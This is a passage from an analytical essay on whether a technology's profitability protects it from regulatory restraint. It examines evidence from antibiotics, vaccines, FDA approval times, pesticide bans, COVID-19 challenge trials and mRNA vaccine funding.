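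A small share of a technology's social value can still be a large sum. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines stood to earn perhaps 1% of the vaccines' social value, but 1% of $17.4 trillion is $174 billion, which could pay for a great deal of lobbying.

### Antibiotics, a vaccine and a test

The best direct comparison of private and social value across similar products is *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* (Sertkaya, Eyraud and colleagues, 2014), a study for the US Department of Health and Human Services. For each of six kinds of infection, it estimated what a new antibiotic would be worth to American society and to a company deciding whether to begin laboratory and animal tests. It also estimated both values for a vaccine against middle-ear infections and a rapid test for MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics.

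| Product | Worth to developer | Worth to society | Developer's value as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for middle-ear infections | −$3 million | $487 million | below zero |
| Antibiotic for skin infections | $27 million | $584 million | 4.6% |
| Antibiotic for pneumonia caught outside hospital | $37 million | $9,375 million | 0.4% |
| Antibiotic for abdominal infections | $9 million | $1,069 million | 0.8% |
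| Antibiotic for urinary infections | $22 million | $6,065 million | 0.4% |
| Antibiotic for pneumonia caught in hospital | −$4 million | $12,166 million | below zero |
| Vaccine against middle-ear infections | $515 million | $2,281 million | 23% |
| Rapid test for MRSA | $329 million | $22,100 million | 1.5% |

Of the six antibiotics, the one for pneumonia caught in hospital has the greatest value to society but a negative expected value to its developer. It would take about 12 years to reach the market, compared with nine years for the one that treats skin infections. Existing drugs approved for pneumonia caught in hospital have US sales of about $3.5 billion a year, less than half those of drugs approved for pneumonia caught outside hospital. Sertkaya and colleagues suggest that a company would want an expected value of about $100 million before starting work, though they admit this threshold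 is somewhat arbitrary. None of the six antibiotics comes close to it.

The private values are so low partly because most candidates fail. Multiplying the success rates that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed for each stage of testing gives a 3.3% chance of reaching the market. Companies also have to wait for their money, because doctors save a new antibiotic for patients whose infections resist the old ones, to delay resistance to the new drug. The antibiotic Cubicin went on sale in the United States in 2003, earned $68 million in 2004 and did not pass $500 million a year until 2009.

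The social values depend on very rough assumptions. Sertkaya and colleagues assumed that existing drugs fail in 20% of patients, that these patients stay ill 50% longer, and that a new drug would let them recover as quickly as other patients. This would reduce the burden of illness by 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. They had no data on how long patients with resistant infections stay ill, so the 50% is a guess. They then applied the 9% to deaths as well as to days of illness. They attributed about 82,000 deaths a year to hospital-acquired pneumonia and valued each life at $4.77 million, so a 9% reduction in those deaths is worth about $35 billion a year.

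Discounting widens the gap further. Sertkaya and colleagues discounted the developer's income at 11% a year, because investors demand a high return on risky projects, but discounted society's benefits at only 3%. A dollar that arrives in 15 years is worth 21 cents at the higher rate and 64 cents at the lower one. The estimates are also very uncertain. The private value of the antibiotic for pneumonia caught outside hospital could be from −$18 million to $330 million, and its social value from $706 million to $72 billion. Still, for three of the six infections the lowest plausible social value exceeds the highest plausible private one, so better data would probably not reverse the conclusion.

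These figures are more useful for explaining neglect than for explaining restraint. They estimate what a company would earn from a project it has not yet started, after subtracting everything it would have to spend. A company that has already paid for its trials no longer has to weigh that expense. Cubicin earned its maker about $915 million in 2012, so the maker would have fought hard against a ban that year, even if antibiotics look like a terrible investment to a company choosing a new project. How much private profit protects a product may therefore depend on when critics object to it.

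The ear vaccine has by far the highest share in the table. Its developer keeps 23% of its social value after paying for development, about ten times Nordhaus's average. The share is high because Sertkaya and colleagues assumed that middle-ear infections kill nobody, not because the vaccine is especially lucrative for its importance. Its social value therefore excludes the value of lives saved, which dominates the figures for pneumonia. Products that save lives tend to have low capture shares because economists value a life at far more than anyone pays for a drug.

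The same effect appears in research on medicine as a whole. *The Value of Medical Innovation Versus Industry Rewards* puts the median share that drug suppliers capture at 18% if a year of healthy life is worth $150,000 and 6% if it is worth $450,000, with the suppliers' income the same in both cases. These figures are upper bounds. Both are higher than Nordhaus's 2.2%, which fits his remark that drug companies seem to capture much of the value of new products while their patents last.

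### Why prevention can pay less than treatment

Repeat sales are a common but weak explanation for why companies prefer drugs to vaccines, as VoxEU's *Vaccines, drugs, and Zipf distributions* points out. Patients buy a vaccine only once, but if it saves them from a lifetime of treatment, they should be willing to pay as much for it as all that treatment would have cost.

The economists Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder suggest that the difference comes from what buyers know. People buy a vaccine before they fall ill, when some are at much greater risk than others and the seller can't tell who they are. They buy a treatment afterwards, when everyone who needs it is in the same position. VoxEU gives an example with 100 people and a disease that does $100 of harm to each person who catches it. Ten people are certain to catch it, and the other 90 each have a 10% chance, so on average 19 people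 fall ill. The vaccine and the treatment both work perfectly and cost nothing to make.

| | Buyers | Maker earns | Harm avoided | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine at $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,900 | 53% |
| Vaccine at $100 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100% |
| Treatment at $100 | 19 | $1,900 | $1,900 | 100% |

People at low risk will pay at most $10 for the vaccine, because they have a 10% chance of losing $100. The maker can charge $10 and sell to everybody, or charge $100 and sell only to the ten people who are certain to fall ill. Either way it earns $1,000. At $100 it captures all the value the vaccine creates, but nine people whom the vaccine would have protected still fall ill. The treatment earns $1,900, so a company would choose it over the vaccine even if it cost up to $900 more to develop, or cured only slightly more than 53% of patients.

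The gap disappears if everyone faces the same risk. If all 100 people had a 19% chance of catching the disease, each would pay $19 for the vaccine, and it would also earn $1,900. Vaccines do worst when a few people are at very high risk and many are at low risk, in proportions that make every price bring in the same low revenue.

Kremer and Snyder (2015), in *Preventives Versus Treatments*, tested the idea on real diseases. VoxEU's version of the calculation, which estimates Americans' risk of HIV from the number of sexual partners they reported in a survey, suggests that an HIV vaccine would earn about a quarter as much as a drug. A product that prevented heart attacks would earn about 40% as much as one that treated them. For human papillomavirus, which is much more common than HIV, the ratio of vaccine to drug revenue is more than twice as high as for HIV. This may help explain why companies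 have developed a vaccine for that virus but not for HIV, although HIV could simply be a harder scientific problem. Kremer and Snyder also found that companies were less likely to have developed vaccines for diseases with the unfavourable pattern of risk, but found no such difference for drugs. Scientific difficulty explains that result less easily, unless those diseases are difficult only for vaccines.

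Kremer and Snyder describe another disadvantage of vaccines in *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?* A vaccine that stops a disease from spreading shrinks its own market, because fewer people then need protection. People who count on their neighbours to get vaccinated may also skip the vaccine themselves.

The argument about hidden risks assumes that a single company sells to individuals at one price. It applies much less to vaccines that governments buy, because a government doesn't need to know who will fall ill and could pay $1,900 for all 100 people in the example. COVID-19 vaccine prices were low because of political and social limits on what companies could charge in a pandemic. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a treatment will be the better investment. Sertkaya and colleagues valued the ear infection vaccine at $515 million to its developer and an antibiotic for the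 same infection at less than zero. Ear infections are extremely common, which should reduce the vaccine's disadvantage, and the antibiotic has to compete with cheap older drugs.

### Low shares are normal

If Nordhaus is right, makers keep only 2% of the value of the average American innovation, and that average includes innovations nobody tried to stop. Finding that the makers of a restrained technology would have kept only 2% of its value would therefore be little evidence for the capture hypothesis.

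Suppose that 95% of technologies have a capture share below 20%, and that people restrain 1% of technologies. Even if every restrained technology were in the low-share group, learning that a technology was in that group would raise its estimated chance of restraint only from 1% to about 1.05%, which is too little to help predict whether people will restrain it.

The 95% is invented for illustration, and an average doesn't show how many technologies have high shares. The shares for the products that Sertkaya and colleagues compared ranged from below zero to 23%, so shares vary somewhat, as a test of the hypothesis requires. But shares from different studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Nordhaus counted profit above the normal return, Sertkaya and colleagues subtracted the cost of development, and the figures for COVID-19 vaccines are sales. Wagner, Chava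 and colleagues, in *What Proportion of the Total Value Generated by New Drugs*, define the makers' portion as total net revenue, which would give a much higher share than Nordhaus's method for the same drug. Comparing a restrained technology's share from one study with an unrestrained technology's share from another could show a large difference that comes entirely from the definitions.

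## Statistical studies of profit, investment and regulatory speed

A study that applies one definition to many products avoids some of the problems of comparing capture shares. Much of the relevant work concerns medicines. Companies need permission to test and sell them, so there are dated records of what companies tried to develop and how long regulators took to decide. There is good evidence that profit attracts investment, but much less that it helps a product get past a reluctant regulator.

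### Higher earnings bring more research

Three American policies meant to get more people vaccinated also made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government created a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines, protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination.

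Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, counted new clinical trials of vaccines between 1983 and 1999. To account for general growth in vaccine research, she compared the six diseases the policies affected with 26 they didn't. Companies had been starting about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease, and the policies added another 1.2 to 1.3 a year. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the end of the data. Before the policies, trials had not been rising faster for the affected diseases than for the others, so companies with promising vaccines probably hadn't lobbied for the policies.

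Companies spent little on extra trials compared with the extra sales they could expect. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected sales by $518 million and $98 million a year, an average of $308 million. The 1.2 extra trials cost about $19 million, at $16.2 million each, so companies spent roughly 6 cents on trials for each extra dollar of expected sales. Finkelstein points out that only 40% of vaccine trials lead to an approved product, which then has to share the market with its rivals.

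She found no clear increase in animal tests or patents, which come earlier in development. Each of the six diseases already had a vaccine, so her results concern improvements to existing products. For most of the diseases, she judged the extra research socially wasteful, because companies were mainly competing for one another's customers.

Changes in a country's age structure provide another test, because they have little to do with progress in pharmaceutical research. When a large generation reaches middle age, the market for the medicines that middle-aged people take grows. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2003) used such changes in the United States to estimate the potential market for each category of drug. A market that was 1% larger attracted 4% to 6% more new drugs. Many were generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), but the published version of the paper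 also found a large effect on non-generic drugs, including those with a new active ingredient.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. If 6% more drugs share a market that has grown by only 1%, average sales per drug fall by about 5%. Companies might accept this for generics, which are cheap to develop, but it is harder to see why anyone would pay to develop an entirely new drug when expected sales are falling.

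Patents can make one drug more profitable than another that is just as useful. An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. When a company applies just before it starts testing a drug in people, trials of 4 years leave up to 16 years of protected sales, and trials of 14 years leave up to 6. Trials are shorter for drugs that treat late-stage cancer than for drugs that treat early-stage cancer or prevent it. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, found that private investment favours the projects with short trials. They suggest two possible reasons, the fixed patent term and companies caring too little about distant profits.

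One remedy the study analyses is to let companies prove a drug's benefit with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements other than survival. If trials end sooner, more of the patent term remains when the drug goes on sale. By the same reasoning, requiring longer trials makes a drug less profitable, so a strict safety rule can reduce the profit that would have paid for a campaign against the rule.

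Slow regulatory decisions may also discourage investment. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review drugs it approved between 1999 and 2005. Companies had fewer drugs in development for the kinds of illness where approval took longer. This evidence is weaker than Finkelstein's because some illnesses may simply be hard to treat, which could cause both the slow reviews and the lack of interest. If slow reviews do put companies off, this is another case of restraint reducing investment rather than the reverse.

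These studies support the claim that low earnings lead to neglect. They don't test whether high earnings protect a technology from its critics, because they measure what companies chose to develop, not what happened when somebody tried to stop them. The vaccine injury fund comes closest to such a test, since lawsuits are one way that people harmed by a product can restrain its makers. The government removed most of the threat of lawsuits to keep existing vaccines available, which suggests that a technology's value to the public can also protect it.

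### How quickly the drug regulator decides

The FDA keeps each new drug off the American market until it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a long review is a temporary restraint. If profit weakens restraint, we might expect lucrative drugs to be approved faster.

Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, studied the time from a drug's first patent application to its approval. The average had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since Congress tightened the law in 1962. They found that companies developed important drugs faster and the FDA approved them faster, and concluded that other researchers had probably overstated the harm from the delay. This finding is compatible with the capture hypothesis but is only a weak test of it. Drugs that matter more to patients often earn more, so companies have a reason to develop them quickly even if the regulator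 cares only about patients.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested the influence of money more directly. It analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 onwards, including many the FDA had not approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15% of those from the smallest. Earlier researchers had mostly left out unapproved drugs and so underestimated this advantage. Including these drugs more than doubled the estimated effect of a company's sales.

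The table shows how some differences between drugs correlated with review time. The estimates come from several versions of the analysis that held different factors constant, so they are only roughly comparable. For approved drugs, review took about 25 months on average.

| Difference between two drugs | Difference in review time |
|---|---|
| Company's yearly sales are $5.8 billion instead of $2.1 billion | 2 months shorter |
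| Company has submitted 6 more drugs before | 3 months shorter |
| Company is foreign instead of American | 2 months shorter |
| Company is 51 years older | 3 months longer |
| Drug is the tenth for its disease instead of the first | 2 months longer |
| Newspaper has printed 289 more stories about the disease | 8.7 months shorter |

If large companies were buying favours, the ones that lobbied most should have received the fastest decisions. Carpenter and colleagues tested this using each company's lobbying spending in 1997 and 1998. A company might lobby because the FDA is treating it badly, which would hide any benefit from lobbying. They therefore also predicted how much each company would lobby from characteristics such as how many of its drugs were at an early stage. In some versions of the analysis, companies that lobbied more got faster decisions. The effect disappeared in every version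 once they controlled for how many drugs a company had previously submitted, and it reappeared in only one when they added further controls.

Other results are also hard to explain by political influence. Foreign companies' drugs were approved sooner, even though American law bars those companies from contributing directly to election campaigns. Long-established companies waited longer for approval, despite having had decades to build political connections.

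Familiarity explains more of the large companies' advantage. FDA officials cannot directly see how careful a company is, but they learn about it from each drug it submits, so they decide faster on drugs from companies they know well. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) had set out this theory in a mathematical model in which large producers get faster approval from a regulator they do not control. In the data, familiarity accounted for between 30% and 55% of the large companies' advantage. Together with the FDA's tendency to favour the first drugs for a disease, which the researchers attribute to pressure from patients, it accounted for as much as 70%. The remaining 30% or more could include some political influence.

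The lobbying test has weaknesses. It applies two years of spending to decisions made over two decades, although the researchers argue that companies' lobbying changes little from year to year. They also note that companies rarely lobby for approval of a particular drug. Companies usually lobby for research funding or changes to clinical trial rules, which could benefit them before the FDA's final review begins.

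A company's sales are a poor measure of what one drug will earn, which is a more basic problem for the capture hypothesis. A huge company may submit a drug for a rare disease, and a start-up's only product may be worth billions. The number of people with a disease is a rough guide to the size of the market for its treatments. Carpenter and colleagues found that neither this number nor the death rate had a detectable effect on review times, although they had to leave about a third of the drugs out of that analysis because of missing data.

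Revenue from approved drugs would not be a reliable measure either, because it leaves out the candidates that failed. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (*Developing Novel Drugs*, 2017) found that candidates with unusual chemical structures are less likely to win approval than those that resemble existing drugs, but bring in more revenue if they succeed.

### Patients, newspapers and companies

The largest effect in the table is for press coverage, which Carpenter and colleagues measured by counting *Washington Post* stories that mentioned the disease. They accounted for how common and how deadly the disease was, so the effect does not seem to come entirely from medical need. But 289 stories is a lot, since the average disease appeared in about 70 in 1995 and a few famous diseases in far more. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on diseases such as AIDS, which differed from most others in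 more than press coverage.

AIDS activism shows how patients could change a regulator's incentives. Fear of blame gives FDA officials a reason to wait, because withdrawing a dangerous drug doesn't repair the agency's reputation. In the 1980s, AIDS activists made the harm caused by waiting visible too. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes someone who recalled that officials had not realised "they were protecting people to death". Political pressure eased after the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA did not approve later AIDS drugs as quickly until 1992, although they were arguably better in many respects.

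Established patient organisations had a different effect. Well-funded groups such as the American Heart Association were associated with faster reviews mainly when several drugs for the condition were already available. The first drug for a disease may not need much help, because officials can see that patients have no alternative. For the twentieth high blood pressure drug, a patient organisation may have to remind officials that patients are waiting.

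The evidence therefore favours organised users over lobbying by makers as an explanation for regulatory speed. But the two are not independent. Large companies may work with patient groups, set up their own, or choose diseases whose patients are well organised. When Carpenter and colleagues took account of patients' organisations and press coverage, the estimated effect of company sales fell by another 21%. ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* reports that drug companies pay many of the witnesses at approval hearings. A former FDA employee complained that people who died in a trial never appear at these hearings.

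If companies pay for patients to speak to regulators, profit may be speeding up approval in a way that a study of lobbying expenditure would miss. Companies would find this harder with a technology that has few grateful users, because they can pay a patient's travel expenses but must first find a patient who wants the drug.

Companies can also pay openly for faster reviews, and since 1992 they have paid fees that add to the FDA's budget. Some critics say that this has made the agency too eager to approve drugs. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and Smith examined 843 applications and found that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. A profitable industry can thus reduce delays without corrupting anybody if the regulator is slow because it is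 short of staff. Extra staff would help much less if officials were waiting because they thought the product was dangerous.

Studies of final reviews also start late in a drug's development. Clinical trials, which the FDA supervises, have traditionally taken more than half of the time needed to bring a drug to market. The FDA can slow trials or ask for more tests, and some companies give up before submitting the drug. A rich company can afford to continue for longer. If money protects products mainly at this stage, Carpenter and colleagues would not have seen it, because their sample contains only submitted drugs.

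### Industries with something to lose

Lobbying may be more effective at hindering a new technology than at speeding one up. In Stigler's example, railways opposed trucks. Comin and Hobijn (2009) looked for similar resistance in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, which covers the spread of 20 technologies across 23 countries over two centuries.

They compared technologies that compete with a close predecessor, as trucks competed with railways, with technologies that don't. Established industries have a strong reason to obstruct only the first kind. Comparing countries where lobbies can easily obstruct competitors with countries where this is hard would not have been enough, because the two groups might adopt all technologies at different speeds for other reasons.

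Comin and Hobijn tested several features of political institutions that should make obstruction easier or harder. Each had a significantly larger effect on technologies that competed with a predecessor, which is a sign of resistance. Suppose, using invented figures, that after 20 years a technology with no predecessor has reached 60% of its potential users in countries where obstruction is difficult and 50% where it is easy. The 10-point difference must have some cause other than a threatened industry. If a technology with a predecessor has reached 60% and 30%, the difference is 30 points, and the extra 20 points are a sign of resistance.

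They inferred the lobbying from this pattern and did not observe it. Political institutions might also affect how much old equipment a country has, and people with plenty of usable old equipment have less reason to buy something new. A country could then be slow to replace its railways even if no railway company lobbied.

In the lobbying contest described earlier, these results are evidence about D, the stake of organised opponents, not R, the stake of the new technology's makers. Even if a technology is lucrative, the industry it is replacing may obstruct it for years. As with the limits on trucks, though, such obstruction counts as restraint only if it succeeds by making people worry about safety.

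### Decisions to ban pesticides

Decisions about pesticides are a more direct test, because regulators were considering whether to ban products already on sale. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) studied cancer-causing pesticides that went through a special review at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1975 and 1989. The agency could cancel a pesticide's registration, which ended its legal use, or let the registration continue.

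Cropper and colleagues found that the EPA weighed the benefits of the products it regulated against their risks to health and the environment, contrary to some claims that it ignored the benefits. They also found that pressure from interest groups affected its decisions. This is better evidence about restraint than studies of drug approval times, because it examined bans rather than delays of a few months.

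The interest groups included pesticide users as well as environmentalists. According to Resources for the Future's *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, one aim of the research was to test whether a ban became less likely when growers' organisations took part in the review. Like Stigler's truck-owning farmers, growers have their own reason to defend a pesticide, whatever its manufacturer earns from it.

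The choice of regulator was political too. The Department of Agriculture regulated pesticides before the EPA existed. The government moved the job partly because critics thought the department paid too little attention to environmental and consumer groups. An analysis of the EPA's decisions starts after the growers had lost that dispute, so it may understate how much a friendly regulator protects an industry.

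Even the pesticide decisions leave it unclear whether the manufacturers' profits mattered. Growers buy a pesticide because it saves them money or crops, so the most useful pesticides tend to have the highest sales. A regulator that cared about growers and ignored manufacturers would still tend to spare the profitable products.

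## Vaccines and antibiotics: held back or left unfunded

The pesticides the EPA reviewed were already earning money for their manufacturers, but several of the slowed technologies that Grace and Heninger list are medical ones that almost nobody was selling yet. This makes it harder to tell whether critics held them back or nobody wanted to pay for them. The table sorts six episodes by whether each technology would have gone ahead without objections.

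| Episode | Did worries hold it back? | Makers' expected earnings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Somewhat | At most a few billion dollars | Weak case of restraint, with some neglect |
| Strep A vaccines, 1979–2005 | Yes | Probably low | Both |
| Publicly funded mRNA vaccine projects, 2025 | Yes | Low without public money | Both |
| Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, 2026 | For some months | High | Brief restraint |
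| Penicillin, 1928–1939 | No | Unknown | Mostly technical difficulty |
| New antibiotics since about 2000 | Only their use | Low | Neglect, partly caused by restraint |

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the disease. In an ordinary late-stage (phase 3) trial, they vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to fall ill naturally, which usually takes many months or years. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and can finish in two months.

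Preparing for the trial takes longer than running it. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the steps. Researchers write a protocol and get an ethics board to approve it. They learn to produce the virus to pharmaceutical standards, then look for a dose that causes mild symptoms by starting with tiny amounts and increasing them. They also need isolation units where volunteers can get excellent care without infecting anyone outside. This typically takes at least 12 to 18 months, though eight might be possible.

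Researchers have run dozens of human challenge trials, for diseases including malaria, cholera and typhoid. *Unblocking Human Challenge Trials for Faster Progress* (Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison, 2024) cites a review of trials between 1980 and 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants. Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison both work for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials. Some older experiments were much worse. From 1954 to 1971, researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook School. Outrage at Willowbrook and other scandals led Congress to pass a law in 1974 creating institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether a medical study in the United States is ethical.

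In March 2020, three academics proposed replacing phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines with challenge trials. 1Day Sooner eventually found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted to take part. But the first COVID-19 challenge study, in London, did not begin until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

### What two months were worth, and to whom

Heninger assumed that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their phase 3 trials. Those trials took four months and a challenge trial would have taken two, so the world would have had vaccines two months sooner. To value the two months, he used an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion. Spreading this evenly over 25 months gives:

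$10 trillion × 2/25 = $0.8 trillion

$22 trillion × 2/25 = $1.8 trillion

These totals include the value of 90,000 to 110,000 American lives. Heninger suggested multiplying the dollar totals by four to get a rough world figure, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. That gives $3.2 trillion to $7.2 trillion.

Pfizer and Moderna each took in tens of billions of dollars from their vaccines, at profit margins of 25% to 60%. At those margins, a company with sales of $40 billion a year makes $1.7 billion to $4 billion of profit in two months. This fits Heninger's guess that either company would have earned billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier, which he concluded gave them a substantial incentive to hurry. Yet that profit is only 0.02% to 0.13% of the benefit to the world. Even if each company had gained $4 billion, their combined share would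 have been at most 0.25%, near the bottom of the range calculated earlier for COVID-19 vaccine capacity as a whole.

Korzekwa doubted that the companies could have captured the value of an earlier launch, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. If customers would have bought the same number of doses anyway, the company only gets its money sooner, as with the fixed contracts described earlier. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $10 billion to $24 billion of profit two months early is worth between $160 million and $380 million. The company might also take sales from a slower rival, but that would not raise the makers' combined earnings.

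Korzekwa's view seems closer to the truth for 2020, since the American government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. But the disagreement is about the sum, and the capture share was tiny on either view. If a low share makes a technology easy to restrain, challenge trials should have been very easy to restrain.

The most serious of several weaknesses in the estimate of the social benefit is the assumption that researchers could have been ready by July. If they had started in March, they would have had four months, half of Heninger's own minimum of eight. The British team began exploring the idea by May 2020, with government support, and infected its first volunteers ten months later. A team that started in March and needed eight months would have begun its trial in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results.

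Heninger also assumed that getting a vaccine two months earlier would have shortened the pandemic by two months of average severity. As a check, he compared American deaths in the year before vaccines became widely available (540,000) with deaths in the year after (430,000). The difference is about 10,000 a month, so two months would have saved about 20,000 lives, roughly a fifth of the main estimate. He thought the lower figure was too low, because new variants arrived in the second year and people took fewer precautions. He thought the main estimate was probably too low as well, since vaccines became widely available just after the worst of the American pandemic.

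Limited factory capacity might also have held vaccines back, since earlier approval saves few lives if there are few doses. Heninger raised this problem for a more radical plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from sick people in March 2020, without any preparation. He calculated that the plan could have brought vaccines forward by six months and saved the United States $2.4 trillion to $5.3 trillion, but called the idea very speculative.

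### Why no company ran one

Executives from the leading companies, Pfizer and Moderna, told a congressional committee on 21 July 2020 that they did not intend to run challenge trials (Rosenheck 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). Their phase 3 trials were about to start. The American government was spending more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, so companies didn't need a challenge trial to decide which candidates to build factories for. The virus was also spreading so widely that ordinary trials could produce results quickly. Rosenheck concludes that a challenge trial could hardly have sped up those first vaccines.

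Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was further behind, and the company feared that the virus might become too rare for an ordinary trial to work. It therefore paid a laboratory in the Netherlands to prepare a strain of the virus for infecting volunteers, but dropped the plan when the ordinary trial finished before the strain was ready. Its preparations suggest that a company would prepare a challenge trial, despite the ethical controversy, if it saw a commercial need for one. Pfizer and Moderna could earn nearly as much with ordinary trials, so they had much less at stake in challenge trials than in vaccines.

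Heninger thought review boards face the same asymmetry between blame and credit as the regulators Korzekwa described. If a study leads to an important discovery, the researchers and their institution gain prestige, but the board that approved it rarely does. Nobody can appeal a board's decision, and boards don't have to justify refusals. Government audits mostly encourage them to document everything.

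The British team chose volunteers who were in no more danger than a healthy 30-year-old, who has a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying and a 1 in 4,902 chance of needing hospital treatment. In a trial of 200 people at that level of risk, the chance that anyone dies is less than 0.1%, but the chance that someone needs hospital treatment is about 4%. A board member who expects blame for the hospital case and no credit for lives saved elsewhere might well refuse to approve the trial.

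Board members don't share in the profits, so fear of blame should make them just as cautious about a trial that would earn its sponsor $100 billion. This rival to the capture hypothesis can be tested. Most American boards belong to a university or hospital, but some are independent businesses that charge researchers for reviews and so have a reason to keep them happy. If profit weakens restraint, these businesses should approve controversial trials more readily than the other boards.

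Review boards cannot be the direct explanation for COVID-19, though, because Pfizer and Moderna never submitted a challenge trial for approval. They may have expected a refusal or feared blame. Rosenheck points out that a volunteer's death could have badly damaged Johnson & Johnson, which was already facing blame for the American opioid crisis. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had to consider public trust in all vaccines. They had a strain of the virus made for challenge trials as a precaution, but Anthony Fauci, the agency's best-known scientist, called such trials a "Plan C or D".

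The best argument for calling the episode restraint is that decades of caution had left nobody ready to act in March 2020. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, and suggests that researchers would be better at them if they had done more. The FDA applies the manufacturing standards for drugs to the virus that volunteers receive, which European and British regulators do not. It also gives companies little guidance on whether it will accept the results as evidence that a vaccine works. Fraser-Urquhart and Morrison argue that these rules make challenge trials slower, more expensive and less commercially attractive. If they are right, restraint had lowered the private value of challenge trials before the pandemic began.

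Some research was also neglected. Challenge trials could have shown how well masks reduce transmission, or whether smaller vaccine doses would protect people. Rosenheck thinks drug companies were unlikely to pay for such studies because the answers wouldn't have increased their profits. The British government, which did not need a profit, put £33.6 million into its challenge trial programme.

### Strep vaccines

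Group A streptococcus, or strep A, is a bacterium that causes sore throats. Repeated infections can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart. Grace's examples of restraint include the FDA's bar on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

The worry came from an experiment in the late 1960s. Researchers gave a strep vaccine to 21 children whose siblings had had rheumatic fever, and two or three of the vaccinated children then developed rheumatic fever themselves. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A ingredients in bacterial vaccines. It allowed a small trial of a more modern vaccine in adults in the early 2000s. In 2005 it repealed the rule on the grounds that it was obsolete and was perceived as an obstacle to research.

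This was restraint, and it fits the capture hypothesis. Most of the people who die from strep A live in poor countries that cannot pay much for a vaccine, so companies had little reason to spend money fighting the rule. But low profit alone may have delayed the vaccine. In 2025, twenty years after the repeal, no strep A vaccine was on sale. Finkelstein found that when American policies raised expected vaccine sales, companies began new trials within about a year. A lucrative market for strep vaccines should also have attracted companies after the repeal, unless the science was very hard or three decades without trials had left few people with the necessary experience.

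The history of vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes severe chest infections in babies and old people, suggests that a formal ban may not have mattered much for strep A. In a trial that began in 1966, an experimental RSV vaccine made the disease worse. Most of the vaccinated infants who caught the virus needed hospital treatment, and two died. The FDA issued no comparable ban, yet the first RSV vaccines went on sale only in 2023. One of them earned more than $1 billion that year, so the delay affected a product with a large market. Scientists needed decades to learn how to make a safe RSV vaccine, and the same may be true of a strep A vaccine.

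### mRNA vaccines after the 2025 cancellations

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for research on such vaccines. Madad argues in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that this reversed scientific progress and endangered millions of people. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines carried more risks than benefits against respiratory viruses. Most experts disagreed, but a worry can lead to restraint even when it is mistaken.

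The decision affected 22 projects, at an average of less than $23 million each. Many were meant for pandemics that might never happen, and a government is usually the only buyer for such products. Most of the work would stop when the government stopped paying, so Kennedy didn't need to prohibit anything. A technology with little private value is easy to restrain this way, without lobbyists fighting over it. Earlier in 2025, the government had also cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. Moderna said it would look for other ways to pay for the project, a mild response compared with its defence of a more valuable product a few months later.

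That product was a seasonal flu vaccine, which people buy every year. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review it. After months of argument with the company, the agency approved it in August for people aged 50 and over, according to Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*. In a large trial, people who received the vaccine had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those who received the comparison vaccine. Pecci describes it as a potential blockbuster, the industry's term for a product that sells more than $1 billion a year. Shortly before the approval, Lupkin (2026), in *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot*, reported that the decision would probably affect the whole biotechnology industry.

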